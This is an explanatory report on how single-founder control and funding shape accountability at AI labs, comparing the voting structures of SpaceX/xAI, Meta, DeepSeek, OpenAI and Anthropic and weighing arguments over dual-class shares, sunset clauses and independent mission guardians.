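# Accountability in AI labs controlled and funded by a single founder

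## What founder control and founder funding mean

An AI lab researches and trains artificial intelligence models. The largest labs build frontier models, which are general-purpose models among the most capable of their time. In a few of these labs, one founder still makes the decisions more or less alone. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta. Elon Musk controls SpaceX, which now contains his lab xAI. Liang Wenfeng controls DeepSeek, the Chinese lab whose cheap and capable model unsettled financial markets in 2025. Elsewhere, a founder or a founder's estate funds a lab without holding any votes in it. This report is about what can make such a person change course.

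Accountability means having to explain a decision to someone who can impose consequences for it. Explanations and consequences can easily occur without each other. Many labs publish a safety framework, a policy on which risks the lab tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a danger threshold. If a lab breaks its own framework and then issues a long and candid explanation, it has been open about its conduct, but it is not accountable if none of the people reading the explanation can sack the chief executive, withhold money, sue or stop the release. Conversely, a shareholder who sells their shares in disgust imposes a small consequence without hearing an explanation. The most direct way to impose consequences is to use the power to halt, meaning the authority to stop the training, release or use of a model. An adviser who can only recommend a stop does not have this power, however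 senior they are.

### Boards, votes and duties

Most AI labs are companies. Shareholders own a company but do not run it. They elect a board of directors, usually once a year, and the board hires the chief executive and can fire them. Each share ordinarily carries one vote, so anyone with more than half the shares can choose the whole board. Some companies also have supervoting shares, held by founders or insiders, that carry several votes each, usually ten. A founder with enough of these can win every shareholder vote while owning a small part of the company. Such a founder tends to get their way on the board too, because any director who disagrees could lose their seat at the next election.

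Directors owe the company and its shareholders a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty of care and loyalty. It constrains directors from enriching themselves at the company's expense or approving a merger without reading the terms. It is a much weaker safeguard against dangerous AI because it protects shareholders, and the people a model harms are usually not shareholders.

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against profit. Anthropic is one, and *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes its directors' task as balancing the interests of shareholders, the interests of people affected by the company's activities, and its public mission. This form changes what directors must consider but not who elects them, so a founder with enough votes to choose the board could run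 a public benefit corporation almost as freely as any other company.

A nonprofit lab is a charity, so it has no shareholders. Its directors, who often choose the board's new members, have a fiduciary duty to its charitable purpose. Nobody can buy the lab or invest in it, so it forgoes the money investors could provide. Stella Biderman leads EleutherAI, a small nonprofit lab with an annual budget under $3 million. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025), a venture capitalist offered to raise $100 million for the lab if its leaders gave up its charitable status, and Biderman declined.

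### Control and funding are separate

A lab is founder-controlled if one founder can decide any vote that appoints or removes its leaders. It is founder-financed if its money comes mainly from one founder's own wealth or companies. It is investor-backed if most of its money comes from outside shareholders, whoever holds the votes, so a lab can be both investor-backed and founder-controlled.

This report distinguishes founder control from founder funding because a founder who lacks either one gives other people leverage. A founder who has the votes but needs outside money must explain himself to funders, who can refuse to provide more. A founder who provides the money but has no votes can be overruled, though he may then stop paying. If a founder has both, nobody else can outvote him or withhold money he needs.

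DeepSeek stopped being a founder-funded lab in 2026, but its founder, Liang, still controls it. He launched it in 2023 with money from his hedge fund, High-Flyer (Griessel, 2026, *Who Owns DeepSeek, The Chinese AI Company?*). It took no outside investment until June 2026, when it raised about 50 billion yuan (roughly $7.4 billion). Around 20 billion of that reportedly came from Liang himself (Jiang, 2026, *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry*). DeepSeek raised a much larger round in the autumn. It has not disclosed the amount, but Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* cites earlier reports of about 105.5 billion yuan, from backers including Tencent, China Mobile and a home appliance maker. If these figures are right, outsiders supplied well over four-fifths of what DeepSeek raised in 2026.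 The autumn round reduced Liang's stake from 81.65% to 67.4%, according to Kommersant's *Состояние основателя DeepSeek выросло до $55 млрд* (2026).

Liang did have to explain himself to the new investors. A source told Jiang that, at an online meeting in May, he informed them that DeepSeek cared only about work that makes models more intelligent. They could have declined to invest, but demand was so strong that DeepSeek raised its target for the autumn round twice. Investors have little leverage in threatening to withhold money when others are waiting to provide it.

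The table places the main labs on both axes as of late 2026.

| Lab | Who decides votes on its leaders | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, before June 2026 | Liang Wenfeng | Liang's hedge fund, High-Flyer |
| DeepSeek, after June 2026 | Liang Wenfeng | Mostly outside investors, plus Liang |
| xAI, inside SpaceX | Elon Musk | SpaceX, which Musk controls and partly owns |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | Meta's own revenue, mostly from advertising |
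| Prometheus | Unknown | Jeff Bezos and outside investors, in unknown proportions |
| Safe Superintelligence | Unknown | Outside investors, including Nvidia |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Unknown | Outside investors |
| Allen Institute for AI | A charity's board; it has no shareholders | Mainly a foundation of the late Paul Allen's, plus grants |
| OpenAI | The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation | Investors and customers |
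| Anthropic | A trust for four of seven directors; the founders jointly for the other three | Investors and customers |
| Google DeepMind | Larry Page and Sergey Brin together, through its parent Alphabet | Alphabet's own revenue |

Meta and xAI are borderline cases of a founder-financed lab. Zuckerberg can spend Meta's advertising revenue on AI without anyone else's agreement, but most of that money belongs to other shareholders. Musk's position at SpaceX is similar. On a strict reading, neither man is paying for his lab. But accountability depends mainly on whether anyone can refuse the founder the money, and other shareholders cannot do so while the parent company can cover the cost from its own resources. In that respect, both labs are more like DeepSeek before June 2026 than a start-up that must go back to its investors every year. Google DeepMind differs from both because its own founders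 sold it to Google in 2014, and Alphabet's two founders have a majority only when they vote together.

Prometheus may be both controlled and funded by its founder, but outsiders can't tell. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, runs it with Vik Bajaj, a former Google X executive, and it aims to do for engineering and manufacturing what language models have done for text. *Jeff Bezos raises $12B for AI that builds things* (Hoffman, 2026) reports that the company had about 150 employees in June 2026, when it announced that it had raised $12 billion at a valuation of $41 billion. Bezos contributed some of that money himself, alongside JPMorgan, BlackRock, Goldman Sachs and others. Prometheus had already raised $6.2 billion, according to PCWPlus' *Jeff Bezos most egy feltaláló AI-ra tett fel 12 milliárd dollárt*. At that valuation, $12 billion buys between a fifth and a third of the company, so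 the earlier shareholders probably still own most of it. The size of Bezos's stake and the number of votes attached to it are not public.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, started Safe Superintelligence in 2024 with two colleagues. People often describe it as his lab, and he is its chief executive, but its money comes from other people. It had raised $7 billion by August 2026, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026). The month before, the chip maker Nvidia had taken what Dina (2026), in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*, calls a substantial stake, which the lab expected to multiply its computing power tenfold within a year. Thinking Machines Lab, led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, has also turned to outside investors. The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions at Roughly $40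 Billion Valuation* reported that the venture firm Accel was in talks to lead its next round. Dina's *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise* (2026) relays a later report that the lab would raise $5 billion to $6 billion, about half of it from Nvidia. A supplier that provides both the chips and much of the money has power over a lab even if it has no voting rights.

Among smaller labs, the Allen Institute for AI is the best-documented case of funding by one person. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, founded it as a nonprofit in 2014 and endowed it with $125 million. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft hires top AI researchers from Allen Institute for AI*, his company Vulcan supported it at first, then his estate, and its main backer is now the Fund for Science and Technology. Other funding includes a $152 million project supported by Nvidia and the US National Science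 Foundation, and about $5 million from Google for a climate model (Bishop, 2026, *Ai2 gets $5M from Google to turn AI weather model into a tool*). No shareholder can outvote the institute's board, but the Fund has changed the institute considerably without having any votes. Earlier in 2026, it turned towards applied uses of AI and began asking the institute to submit proposals for its money. GeekWire reports that these changes contributed to the departure of several top researchers, including the former chief executive.

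Even a very small lab may have several patrons. EleutherAI has drawn on two philanthropic funders and two AI companies.

Clear cases of one founder both controlling and funding a frontier lab are hard to find, mainly because of the cost. By late 2025, training a single frontier-sized model could cost hundreds of millions of dollars, not including data centres, according to an estimate in Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall*. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and received about $137 million in donations in its first four years, roughly a third of it from Musk, The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports. In 2019 it created a for-profit arm because it needed far more.

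Founders' fortunes are also hard to use for funding a lab. Kommersant puts Liang's at $55 billion. His two-thirds stake in DeepSeek, which Yicai Global values at $91.7 billion, would be worth more than that, so nearly all of his wealth must be DeepSeek shares. To spend it on computing power, the central priority of the autumn round according to Global Times' *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round to boost model training, computing power* (2026), he would have to sell some of those shares or borrow against them. A founder in his position pays for the lab by giving up part of it. Several of the most instructive labs for this subject therefore have either founder control or founder funding, but not both.

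### The case for founder control and the case against it

One argument for founder control is that it can protect a lab's original aims from pressure by investors. Safe Superintelligence promised at its founding "no distraction by management overhead or product cycles". Axios' *New bidding war for AI's biggest brains* pointed out at the time that the lab's venture capital backers typically expect a return within five to ten years, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had started with similar manifestos before they began selling AI tools. A founder with a majority of the votes has a better chance of keeping such a promise, because investors who lose patience cannot replace the founder. A controlling founder can also move staff and chips between projects, or shut a project down, more quickly because they don't have to assemble a coalition first.

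The same freedom could also make it easier for a founder to be cautious. If a lab's tests showed that a new model was dangerous, and holding it back would cost a year's revenue, a controlling founder could make that decision alone. A chief executive whom investors can remove would have to persuade them, or the directors they elected, while competitors released their own models.

OpenAI's history lends this some support. In November 2023 its board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. He returned four days later, after a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors, and most of the directors who had voted against him were leaving. Stokel-Walker notes that an independent review attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust and not to safety concerns, so this was not a clear contest between safety and profit. Still, the board had full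 legal authority to fire him, and people with money and jobs at stake reversed its decision in less than a week. They would have found it much harder to reverse the decision of a founder who held most of the votes.

This argument shows that a controlling founder can be cautious, but it gives no reason to expect caution. The founder's votes protect them just as well if they skip the tests as if they delay a release. The argument is therefore only as strong as one's confidence in a particular person, whose views may change and who will not be in charge forever.

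The case against founder control assumes only that the founder can make mistakes. Someone in the lab has to notice a mistake, tell the founder, and be believed, and the people best placed to notice are employees whose careers depend on the founder's good opinion. If the founder hears them out and disagrees, the founder's decision stands. Directors can object, but the founder can replace them. This is tolerable in an ordinary business because the losses fall mainly on shareholders who knew the arrangement when they bought in, whereas a frontier model can harm people who never invested in the lab or bought anything from it.

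Spreading votes among investors does not seem to be a safety measure in itself, but sharing power makes it possible to remove a mistaken leader. As defenders of founder control can fairly point out, the public has no vote in an investor-backed lab either. Shareholders correct errors that cost them money, but they may well reward an error that is profitable for the lab and dangerous for everyone else. Altman's return to OpenAI suggests that a nonprofit board does not reliably stop them. Still, where several parties share power, the leader can lose the job, and a regulator, a trust or a worried group of shareholders has some leverage. OpenAI's directors failed to keep Altman out, but they were able to remove him. If he had held a majority of the votes, he could have replaced them first.

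Some founders share the worry. Dina's *Mira Murati resurfaces with AI governance warning, new product* (2026) reports that Murati, briefly OpenAI's chief executive during those four days, used her first public appearance in 18 months to reflect on the firing and argue that AI has too few structural checks.

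## How a founder obtains and keeps control

Founders usually own all of their company at the start and lose votes each time they sell shares to raise money. Liang still controls DeepSeek because he has kept more than half of its shares. Musk and Zuckerberg each own less than half of their companies and keep control through supervoting shares, which carry more votes than ordinary shares.

### The arithmetic of supervoting shares

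Suppose a founder owns a fraction x of a company, all of it in ten-vote shares, while everyone else holds one-vote shares. The founder then has 10x votes for every 1 − x votes that the others have, so the founder's share of the total vote is

10x / (10x + 1 − x)

If a founder's shares carry ten votes each and everyone else's carry one, a founder who owns a fraction x of the company has 10x/(1 + 9x) of the votes. That is a majority when x is greater than 1/11, or about 9%. A founder with 5% of the company has about 34% of the votes, and a founder with 20% has about 71%. Meta is close to this case, since Mark Zuckerberg owns nearly all of its ten-vote shares and about 13.5% of the company. The formula gives him 61% of the votes, roughly the share Meta reported for him in 2025.

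A founder can therefore sell ten-elevenths of a company before losing a majority of the votes. If the company also issues shares with no votes, the founder's stake can shrink further without loss of control. SpaceX's charter, the *Restated Certificate of Formation*, authorises ten billion non-voting shares. SpaceX had issued none when it went public, but it could use them to pay staff or buy other companies without reducing Musk's share of the votes.

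### The SpaceX charter

SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, so anyone who wants to change who runs xAI now has to go through SpaceX's board and shareholders. SpaceX went public that June, selling Class A shares with one vote each, while Musk and a few other insiders hold Class B shares with ten votes each.

The best figure for Musk's share of the votes in SpaceX is 82.3%, as of mid-June 2026. Reports range from 79% to 85%, mostly because they count different things at different dates. The lowest figure comes from The Next Web's *SpaceX’s public IPO filing confirms Musk and insiders retain dominant voting control* (2026), published in April. The highest describes his position just before the flotation and includes 350 million shares that he had the option to acquire. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a late draft of the prospectus, puts his share just after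 the flotation at 82.4%, or 82.3% if the underwriters bought all the extra shares on offer to them. The final prospectus of 12 June has the same two figures, according to orthogonal.info's *The SpaceX 424B Prospectus Is Free on SEC EDGAR* (2026). The underwriters evidently did buy the extra shares, because the basic offering was worth $75 billion and SpaceX raised $85.7 billion, as The Standard's *Musk discloses 48.4pc stake in SpaceX in regulatory filing* (2026) reports.

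Under ordinary rules, a majority that large could elect every director. The charter also protects Musk if he loses that majority. As long as any Class B shares exist, their holders alone elect 51% of the board, rounded up to a whole director, which means five on a board of eight. All shareholders together elect the rest.

Because of this second protection, Musk needs far less than 1/11 of SpaceX's shares to choose most of its board. He needs only a majority of the Class B shares, however few of those there are. On the June draft's figures, other people held fewer than 500 million Class B shares, out of about 13 billion shares of all kinds. Musk could sell more than nine-tenths of his stake, keep less than 4% of the company, and still choose most of its directors. He can also vote 1.3 billion Class B shares that he will earn only if performance targets are met, and those alone would outvote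 all the other Class B holders. His position also tends to strengthen over time, because a Class B share becomes an ordinary one when its owner sells it to an outsider, and SpaceX may issue new Class B shares only to Musk or to his relatives, trusts and other permitted recipients.

At most companies with supervoting shares, the board can fire the founder as chief executive. The founder can then replace the directors, but someone else is in charge in the meantime. SpaceX's directors cannot remove Musk even temporarily. Under the charter, he serves as chairman and chief executive if he is willing, and removing him from either post, or from the board, takes a majority vote of the Class B shares. If the Class B directors tried to force him out, he could dismiss them without giving a reason or calling a meeting. OpenAI's directors, by contrast, kept Altman out for four days in 2023.

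Under Nasdaq's rules, a company in which one person holds most of the votes is a "controlled company" and does not need a majority of independent directors, or independent committees to set executives' pay and nominate directors. SpaceX told investors that it intended to use such exemptions. They reduce accountability only modestly, since Musk would have chosen the independent directors too. But directors with no other ties to him would have had less to lose by asking awkward questions.

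Shareholders who cannot win a vote can sometimes sue. They usually bring a derivative suit, in which a shareholder sues on the company's behalf, typically against its directors. In Delaware, where SpaceX was incorporated until 2024, even someone with very few shares can bring one. A man with nine Tesla shares persuaded a Delaware judge to cancel Musk's pay package in 2024, although the state's supreme court restored it the following year. SpaceX is now a Texas company, and Texas law lets it set a minimum holding for such suits. It set the minimum at 3% of its shares, worth about $53 billion at the flotation price.

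Shareholders may combine their holdings to reach the 3% needed to sue, but very few groups could reach it. The heads of three of the largest public pension systems in America wrote to Musk about SpaceX's flotation a month before it happened. *Letter to SpaceX re: IPO* (Levine, DiNapoli and Frost, 2026) puts the assets they manage at more than $1 trillion. They would have to invest about a twentieth of that in SpaceX to be able to sue.

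A group that did get to court would have to prove fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of the law or an act beyond the company's legal powers. Carelessness is not enough. If an xAI model caused a disaster after SpaceX's directors failed to read its safety tests, their failure would probably not meet the standard.

SpaceX's rules require shareholders to bring disputes first to the Texas Business Court, a specialised state court. A case goes to private arbitrators in Houston only if another court refuses to transfer it to the Business Court. More importantly, shareholders cannot sue as a class unless SpaceX agrees, so an investor who has lost a few thousand dollars has little reason to pay for a lawsuit alone. SpaceX acknowledges that a judge might refuse to enforce some of these terms.

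### DeepSeek's investors

Liang did not need these arrangements to keep control of DeepSeek. Jiang reports that the June 2026 funding round valued the company at about 400 billion yuan. Outside investors bought about 7.5% of it, and Liang invested in the round himself, which limited the dilution of his stake. The outside investors could not have outvoted him even with full voting rights.

Liang reportedly denied voting rights to DeepSeek's investors, except for a state fund. According to reports of the terms, the other investors own interests in a partnership that holds the shares, and Liang manages the partnership. In this kind of arrangement, the manager casts the votes, while the investors supply the money and receive the profits. The investors without votes also reportedly agreed not to sell for five years.

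The partnership will matter more than it did in June if DeepSeek keeps selling shares. Liang's own stake would eventually fall below half, and he could then need the votes he casts for his investors to keep a majority. The 67.4% he held after the autumn round is just above the two-thirds majority that Chinese company law requires for the biggest decisions, such as a merger or a change to the company's articles. It is unclear whether the autumn investors accepted the same terms as the June investors.

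The economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people can respond to an organisation that is going wrong by complaining and trying to change it, which he called voice, or by leaving, which he called exit. Shareholders exercise voice mainly by voting and exit by selling. Selling can influence a founder even where voting cannot, because a falling share price makes the founder poorer, makes staff who hold shares more likely to leave, and makes it more expensive to raise money.

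Musk's investors have lost their say in how SpaceX is run, but for the most part they can still sell their shares. The Standard reports that SpaceX shares fell by nearly a third between the flotation and the end of July, then rose by 30% in the first half of August. Musk's stake was worth more than $900 billion at the time, so he can gain or lose hundreds of billions of dollars in swings of that size. If the reported terms are right, most of DeepSeek's June investors have no say in the company and cannot sell their stakes until 2031. They can complain to Liang or refuse to invest again, but he doesn't have to act on complaints, and other investors have been queuing to take their place.

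Investors' ability to sell their shares is a crude check on safety, because an accident would lower the share price, and so hurt the founder, only if investors expected it to cost the company money.

### The dispute over dual-class shares

Dual-class companies, which have two classes of voting shares, were controversial long before AI labs adopted the structure. Shortly before SpaceX's flotation, the law professors Bebchuk and Kastiel applied the standard criticisms to Musk in *Even Musk Admirers Should Be Troubled by SpaceX’s Governance*. They make four objections that hold even if he is the best person to run the company.

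The first argument is that someone who is good at creating value won't necessarily divide it fairly. Musk could sell SpaceX's assets to himself cheaply, award himself enormous pay, or take business opportunities that come to the company. The last of these claims is slightly overstated, because SpaceX keeps its claim to opportunities that reach its directors "expressly and solely" in their role at SpaceX, and gives up only the rest. But that exception is narrow. If someone offers Musk a data centre or a promising start-up, and approaches him partly as the head of Tesla, he can take it for himself.

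The second objection is that good leaders decline with age. Musk was 54 when this objection was written, and the structure would protect him just as firmly at 84. It would also protect whoever controls his shares after him, and the prospectus does not name them.

Third, Musk's Class B shares would let him sell most of his stake and keep control, so his interests could diverge from those of the other owners. This is a risk for later, since he still owned nearly half of the company in the summer of 2026.

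Musk has not committed any particular amount of his time to SpaceX, even though the company has promised not to remove him. He spent long periods away from Tesla while he was buying Twitter and later while running DOGE, the US government's cost-cutting project.

Bebchuk and Kastiel advise investors to take these risks into account when deciding what to pay for the shares. A lower price can compensate investors, but it doesn't help people harmed by a model. The objections about decline and attention apply to safety almost unchanged, because a distracted or failing founder would still decide whether to release a dangerous model. The third objection also applies, because a founder who has sold most of his stake loses less money if the lab causes a catastrophe.

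Jeffrey Sonnenfeld and Tian (2026) defend dual-class shares in *SpaceX's supervoting shares put a decades-old governance debate back in play*. They argue that critics misread Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means, who warned in 1932 that ownership and control were separating in large American companies. Critics cite this warning because supervoting shares also separate the two. But Berle and Means were worried about companies with millions of small shareholders, none of whom had enough at stake to supervise the hired managers. A shareholder with most of the votes solves that problem because they can supervise the managers and fire them. Sonnenfeld and Tian also point to successful companies with controlling founders, including Warren Buffett's Berkshire Hathaway, Dell and Alphabet, where supervoting shares gave leaders time for bets that took a decade to pay off. They accept that in many cases the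 structure protected failure.

Their reading of Berle and Means seems right to me as history, but it does not fit SpaceX well.

A controlling shareholder is a useful check on a hired chief executive, as when a family owns a business and employs someone else to run it. Musk, Zuckerberg and Liang are each both controlling shareholder and chief executive, so each holds the power to supervise himself. Successful founder-controlled companies are also weak evidence for founder control, because anyone choosing examples after the fact can find founders whose long bets paid off.

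Large studies of companies provide evidence for both sides. In *The Life-Cycle of Dual-Class Firm Valuation* (2018), Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste compared American dual-class companies with similar companies with a single class of share. Investors valued the dual-class companies more highly when they went public, but the premium faded over roughly six to nine years, while the gap between the controllers' votes and their ownership tended to widen. Hyunseob Kim and Roni Michaely found a similar pattern in *Sticking Around Too Long?* (2019). Young dual-class companies performed at least as well as their peers, but mature ones had lower profit margins and were less innovative.

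This fits Sonnenfeld and Tian's view of young companies and Bebchuk and Kastiel's second objection about older ones. *Extreme Governance* (2010), by Paul Gompers, Joy Ishii and Andrew Metrick, supports Bebchuk and Kastiel's third objection. It found that dual-class companies were worth more when insiders owned more of the company, and less when insiders had more of the votes.

None of these studies can settle what will happen at a particular lab. Founders choose whether to adopt supervoting shares, so dual-class companies may differ from others in ways that the researchers could not measure. The findings are also averages, which may not hold for the exceptional leaders Sonnenfeld and Tian have in mind. It is unclear how old SpaceX is for this purpose, since the company dates from 2002, xAI from 2023 and SpaceX's public shareholders from 2026. The studies measured value, profit and innovation,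 so they are evidence about whether founders remain good at business, which is only loosely related to whether they are careful with dangerous technology.

### Sunset clauses

Founder control may help a company at first and harm it later. A sunset clause makes that control expire by converting supervoting shares into ordinary ones after a set time or event. Groupon, the discount-voucher company, had a time-based clause, and its two main classes of shares merged in 2016, five years after it went public. The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents large American pension funds, has pressed stock exchanges to require a seven-year limit unless each class of shareholders votes to extend it.

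Event-based clauses can address more specific worries. Some end a founder's extra votes when the founder dies or leaves the company, and others when the founder's stake falls below a certain level. The second kind would answer Bebchuk and Kastiel's objection that founders can sell their shares while keeping control. Anthropic's share structure includes an event-based clause for its founders' joint voting power (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

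Some evidence suggests that investors value sunset clauses, which end a founder's extra voting rights. In a 2018 speech, Robert Jackson, then a member of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, compared dual-class companies with and without these clauses. Seven or more years after going public, companies with permanent founder control traded at a substantial discount to those with a sunset clause. However, founders who agree to a sunset clause may already be more responsive to shareholders, so the clause may not explain the whole discount.

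SpaceX's charter has no sunset clause that would end Musk's voting control on a set date, at his death or when his stake falls below a minimum. Adding one would achieve little unless changing it required the other shareholders' consent, because Musk could otherwise remove it. SpaceX lets a simple majority of votes approve changes that might otherwise need a larger one, and Class A shareholders have no general right to a separate vote. Musk holds that majority and chooses most of the directors, so stock exchange rules would be the main obstacle to his removing the clause.

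Even a durable sunset clause, which ends a founder's extra voting rights after a set period or event, may be too slow for AI. DeepSeek unsettled world markets less than two years after its launch. A founder with a seven-year clause could release many generations of models before it took effect, and a clause that depends on the founder's death or departure might not take effect for decades. Once the votes pass to ordinary shareholders, they may be less cautious than the founder was.

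## How investor-backed and nonprofit labs divide control

OpenAI and Anthropic raise their money from investors and customers, but the people who supplied most of it cannot choose most of the directors at either company. That power belongs to a small group of people who pick their own successors. Such a group can get a chief executive dismissed, which only Musk can do at SpaceX, but hardly anyone can dismiss the group.

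### OpenAI's foundation

Since October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation, a charity, has controlled OpenAI Group, the public benefit corporation that runs the business. The Foundation owns about 26% of the company, which would not normally be enough to choose a board, but it alone appoints and removes every director. According to Fried and Reiter's *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, the Foundation can also veto major transactions. Its safety committee can block the release of a model.

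If the company's directors refused to fire Altman, the Foundation could replace them with directors who would. But the two boards have nearly the same members. When Fried and Reiter wrote, Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, was the only Foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board. Stokel-Walker reports that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the Foundation's board in September 2026 and attends the company's board meetings as a nonvoting observer.

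The overlap keeps the Foundation informed, but it means most of its directors supervise themselves. A director who had approved a risky release for the company would have to change their mind to oppose it for the Foundation. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of tax and nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that it is hard for directors with both jobs not to be "dazzled by the potential for profits". Separate boards would not remove the temptation entirely, because the Foundation's wealth depends on its stake in the company.

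Altman has no block of votes to dismiss these directors. According to Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, he selected the current board himself. The directors' loyalty may protect him as well as votes would for now, but votes last longer. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, told Gioino that he doesn't expect the directors to do anything drastic soon, but that a structure has to work for decades, under successors who may be less congenial.

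### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic divides the usual powers of shareholders between its seven co-founders and a trust. The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the board (four of seven directors), according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The trustees have no financial interest in the company. They appoint one another by majority vote for one-year terms, which they can renew indefinitely.

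At the flotation, one of the trust's five seats was vacant. The four trustees were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that this looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trust once had an AI safety specialist, Paul Christiano, who left in 2024 and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board.

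The co-founders own a company called Founder LLC, which holds another special share. That share carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the election of the three directors the trust does not choose. Wise (2026) points out in *Anthropic IPO Live* that any four of the seven founders can decide how to cast that vote. If the founders can't agree, the share follows the votes of the public shareholders.

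Founder LLC's share carries 50.1% of the votes however little of the company the founders own, which gives them more durable control than ordinary supervoting shares would. Lichtenberg reports that each founder owned about 240 million shares and that 846.8 million shares were about 5% of the company, so each had roughly 1.4% and the seven together had about 10%. *Anthropic plans supervoting shares for its founders* (Dina, 2026) gave an earlier estimate of about 2% for the chief executive, Dario Amodei. If the founders' shares carried ten votes each and everyone else's carried one, a 10% stake would give them 53% of the votes. But they have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave them with 2% of the company and only 17% of the votes under the same ten-vote arrangement.

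| Body | What it can decide alone | What it cannot do alone |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | Who sits on the company's board; whether to veto a major transaction or block a release | Manage the company day to day |
| OpenAI's other shareholders | Whether to invest more | Elect a director |
| Anthropic's trust | Who fills most of the board, with a further approval needed for one seat | Manage the company or set its strategy |
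| Anthropic's founders, by a majority of the seven | Who fills the other three seats; the result of general shareholder votes | Remove the trust's directors |
| Anthropic's public shareholders | Nothing, unless the founders are deadlocked | Elect a director |
| Amazon and Google, as Anthropic shareholders | Whether to invest more | Vote on general matters |

The further approval in the table could matter a great deal, because if the trust needs someone else's consent to fill one of its four seats, it can fill only three of the seven by itself. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, mentions the approval but doesn't say who gives it.

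Under Delaware law, the board must approve a merger or charter change before shareholders vote on it. The founders can therefore block a sale of Anthropic, but they cannot force one if the trust's directors oppose it. Those directors could also dismiss Amodei as chief executive over the objections of the other three. On paper, that makes him far more accountable than Musk, Zuckerberg or Liang.

The trust has been slow to use its power. In 2024, when the board had five directors, TIME reported that the trust would be entitled to elect three of them by that November. Its appointees became a majority only in April 2026, according to the business ethicist Ewan Kingston. One of them resigned the next month, and the trust had still not replaced him in early October. That left it without a majority for about five months, with three directors chosen by the trust and three by shareholders. *Anthropic's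 corporate structure* (loops, 2026) explains that the chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest, so the man the trust was supposed to oversee had the casting vote on most questions.

Even a full set of trust appointees might hesitate to defy investors. Anthropic's general counsel told TIME that the appointees owe fiduciary duties to shareholders like any other director, and that public benefit status gives the board "a flexibility, not a mandate". Fried and Reiter write that OpenAI's directors are freer because they must disregard investors' interests on safety and security.

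The trust can also be overruled. Before the flotation, a large enough majority of voting shareholders could rewrite its rules or abolish it. Now, on Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, the founders can overrule it with the employees' support. Anthropic has created a class of employee shares that vote only on certain limited matters, presumably including this one. In 2023, OpenAI's chief executive prevailed over its board with the support of the staff, and Anthropic appears to have given a similar coalition a formal way to overrule the trust.

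Amazon and Google would have no part in that vote. Zinner reports that they own 14.6% and 13.4% of Anthropic, all in shares that do not vote on general matters. Their leverage comes from contracts to supply computing power and, in Google's case, up to $10 billion in further conditional financing. There is no evidence that either company has used this leverage to push Anthropic to be more or less cautious about safety.

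### Guardians who do too much

Fried and Reiter call people like OpenAI's directors and Anthropic's trustees "self-appointed mission guardians". Investors did not choose these guardians, who can sacrifice investors' profits for a public purpose. Fried and Reiter share the usual worry that guardians will do too little, because founders, investors and staff paid in shares all press them to put profit first. They also argue that guardians may do too much. Guardians have no money at stake and investors cannot vote them out, so they may start a fight that costs investors a lot of money and leaves the mission worse off.

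Their main example is the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's. When the consumer goods group Unilever bought it in 2000, Unilever accepted an independent board for the brand. The board's members chose their own successors and could override Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. For about two decades the two sides settled their disputes in private. In July 2021 the independent directors announced, against Unilever's wishes, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the licence of the firm that made and sold its ice cream in Israel. In its public statement, the company objected to sales in the occupied Palestinian territories but promised to stay in Israel by other means. The board's chair said the directors had not approved that promise.

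The announcement provoked counter-boycotts, and several American states sold Unilever investments worth almost $1 billion. An activist investor intervened, the directors and Unilever fought in court, and Unilever's chief executive resigned. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli licensee the permanent right to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls, so the directors' action led to the sales they had wanted to stop. Unilever later dismissed the brand's chief executive, and Jerry Greenfield, one of its two founders, quit in protest. In 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream business, which permanently removed it from the directors' control.

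Fried and Reiter's account of the cost to investors is less convincing. Gioino puts the fall in Unilever's market value over the following months at $20 billion to $26 billion, but much of that probably had little to do with Ben & Jerry's. Unilever cut its forecast for profit margins the week of the announcement, and its shares fell sharply in January 2022 after news of its £50 billion bid for GSK's consumer health business. The directors did much clearer damage to their own cause.

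Fried and Reiter's other example is Altman's brief dismissal from OpenAI. Most of the directors behind it lost their seats, and several of the researchers most concerned about safety eventually left to start competitors. Fried and Reiter recommend what they call a kill switch, which lets a large majority of shareholders remove the guardians. They praise Anthropic for having one and expect it to make the trustees cautious about provoking investors. But they were describing the company before it went public. If Mowshowitz is right, founders and employees now control the switch, and outside investors can no longer count on it.

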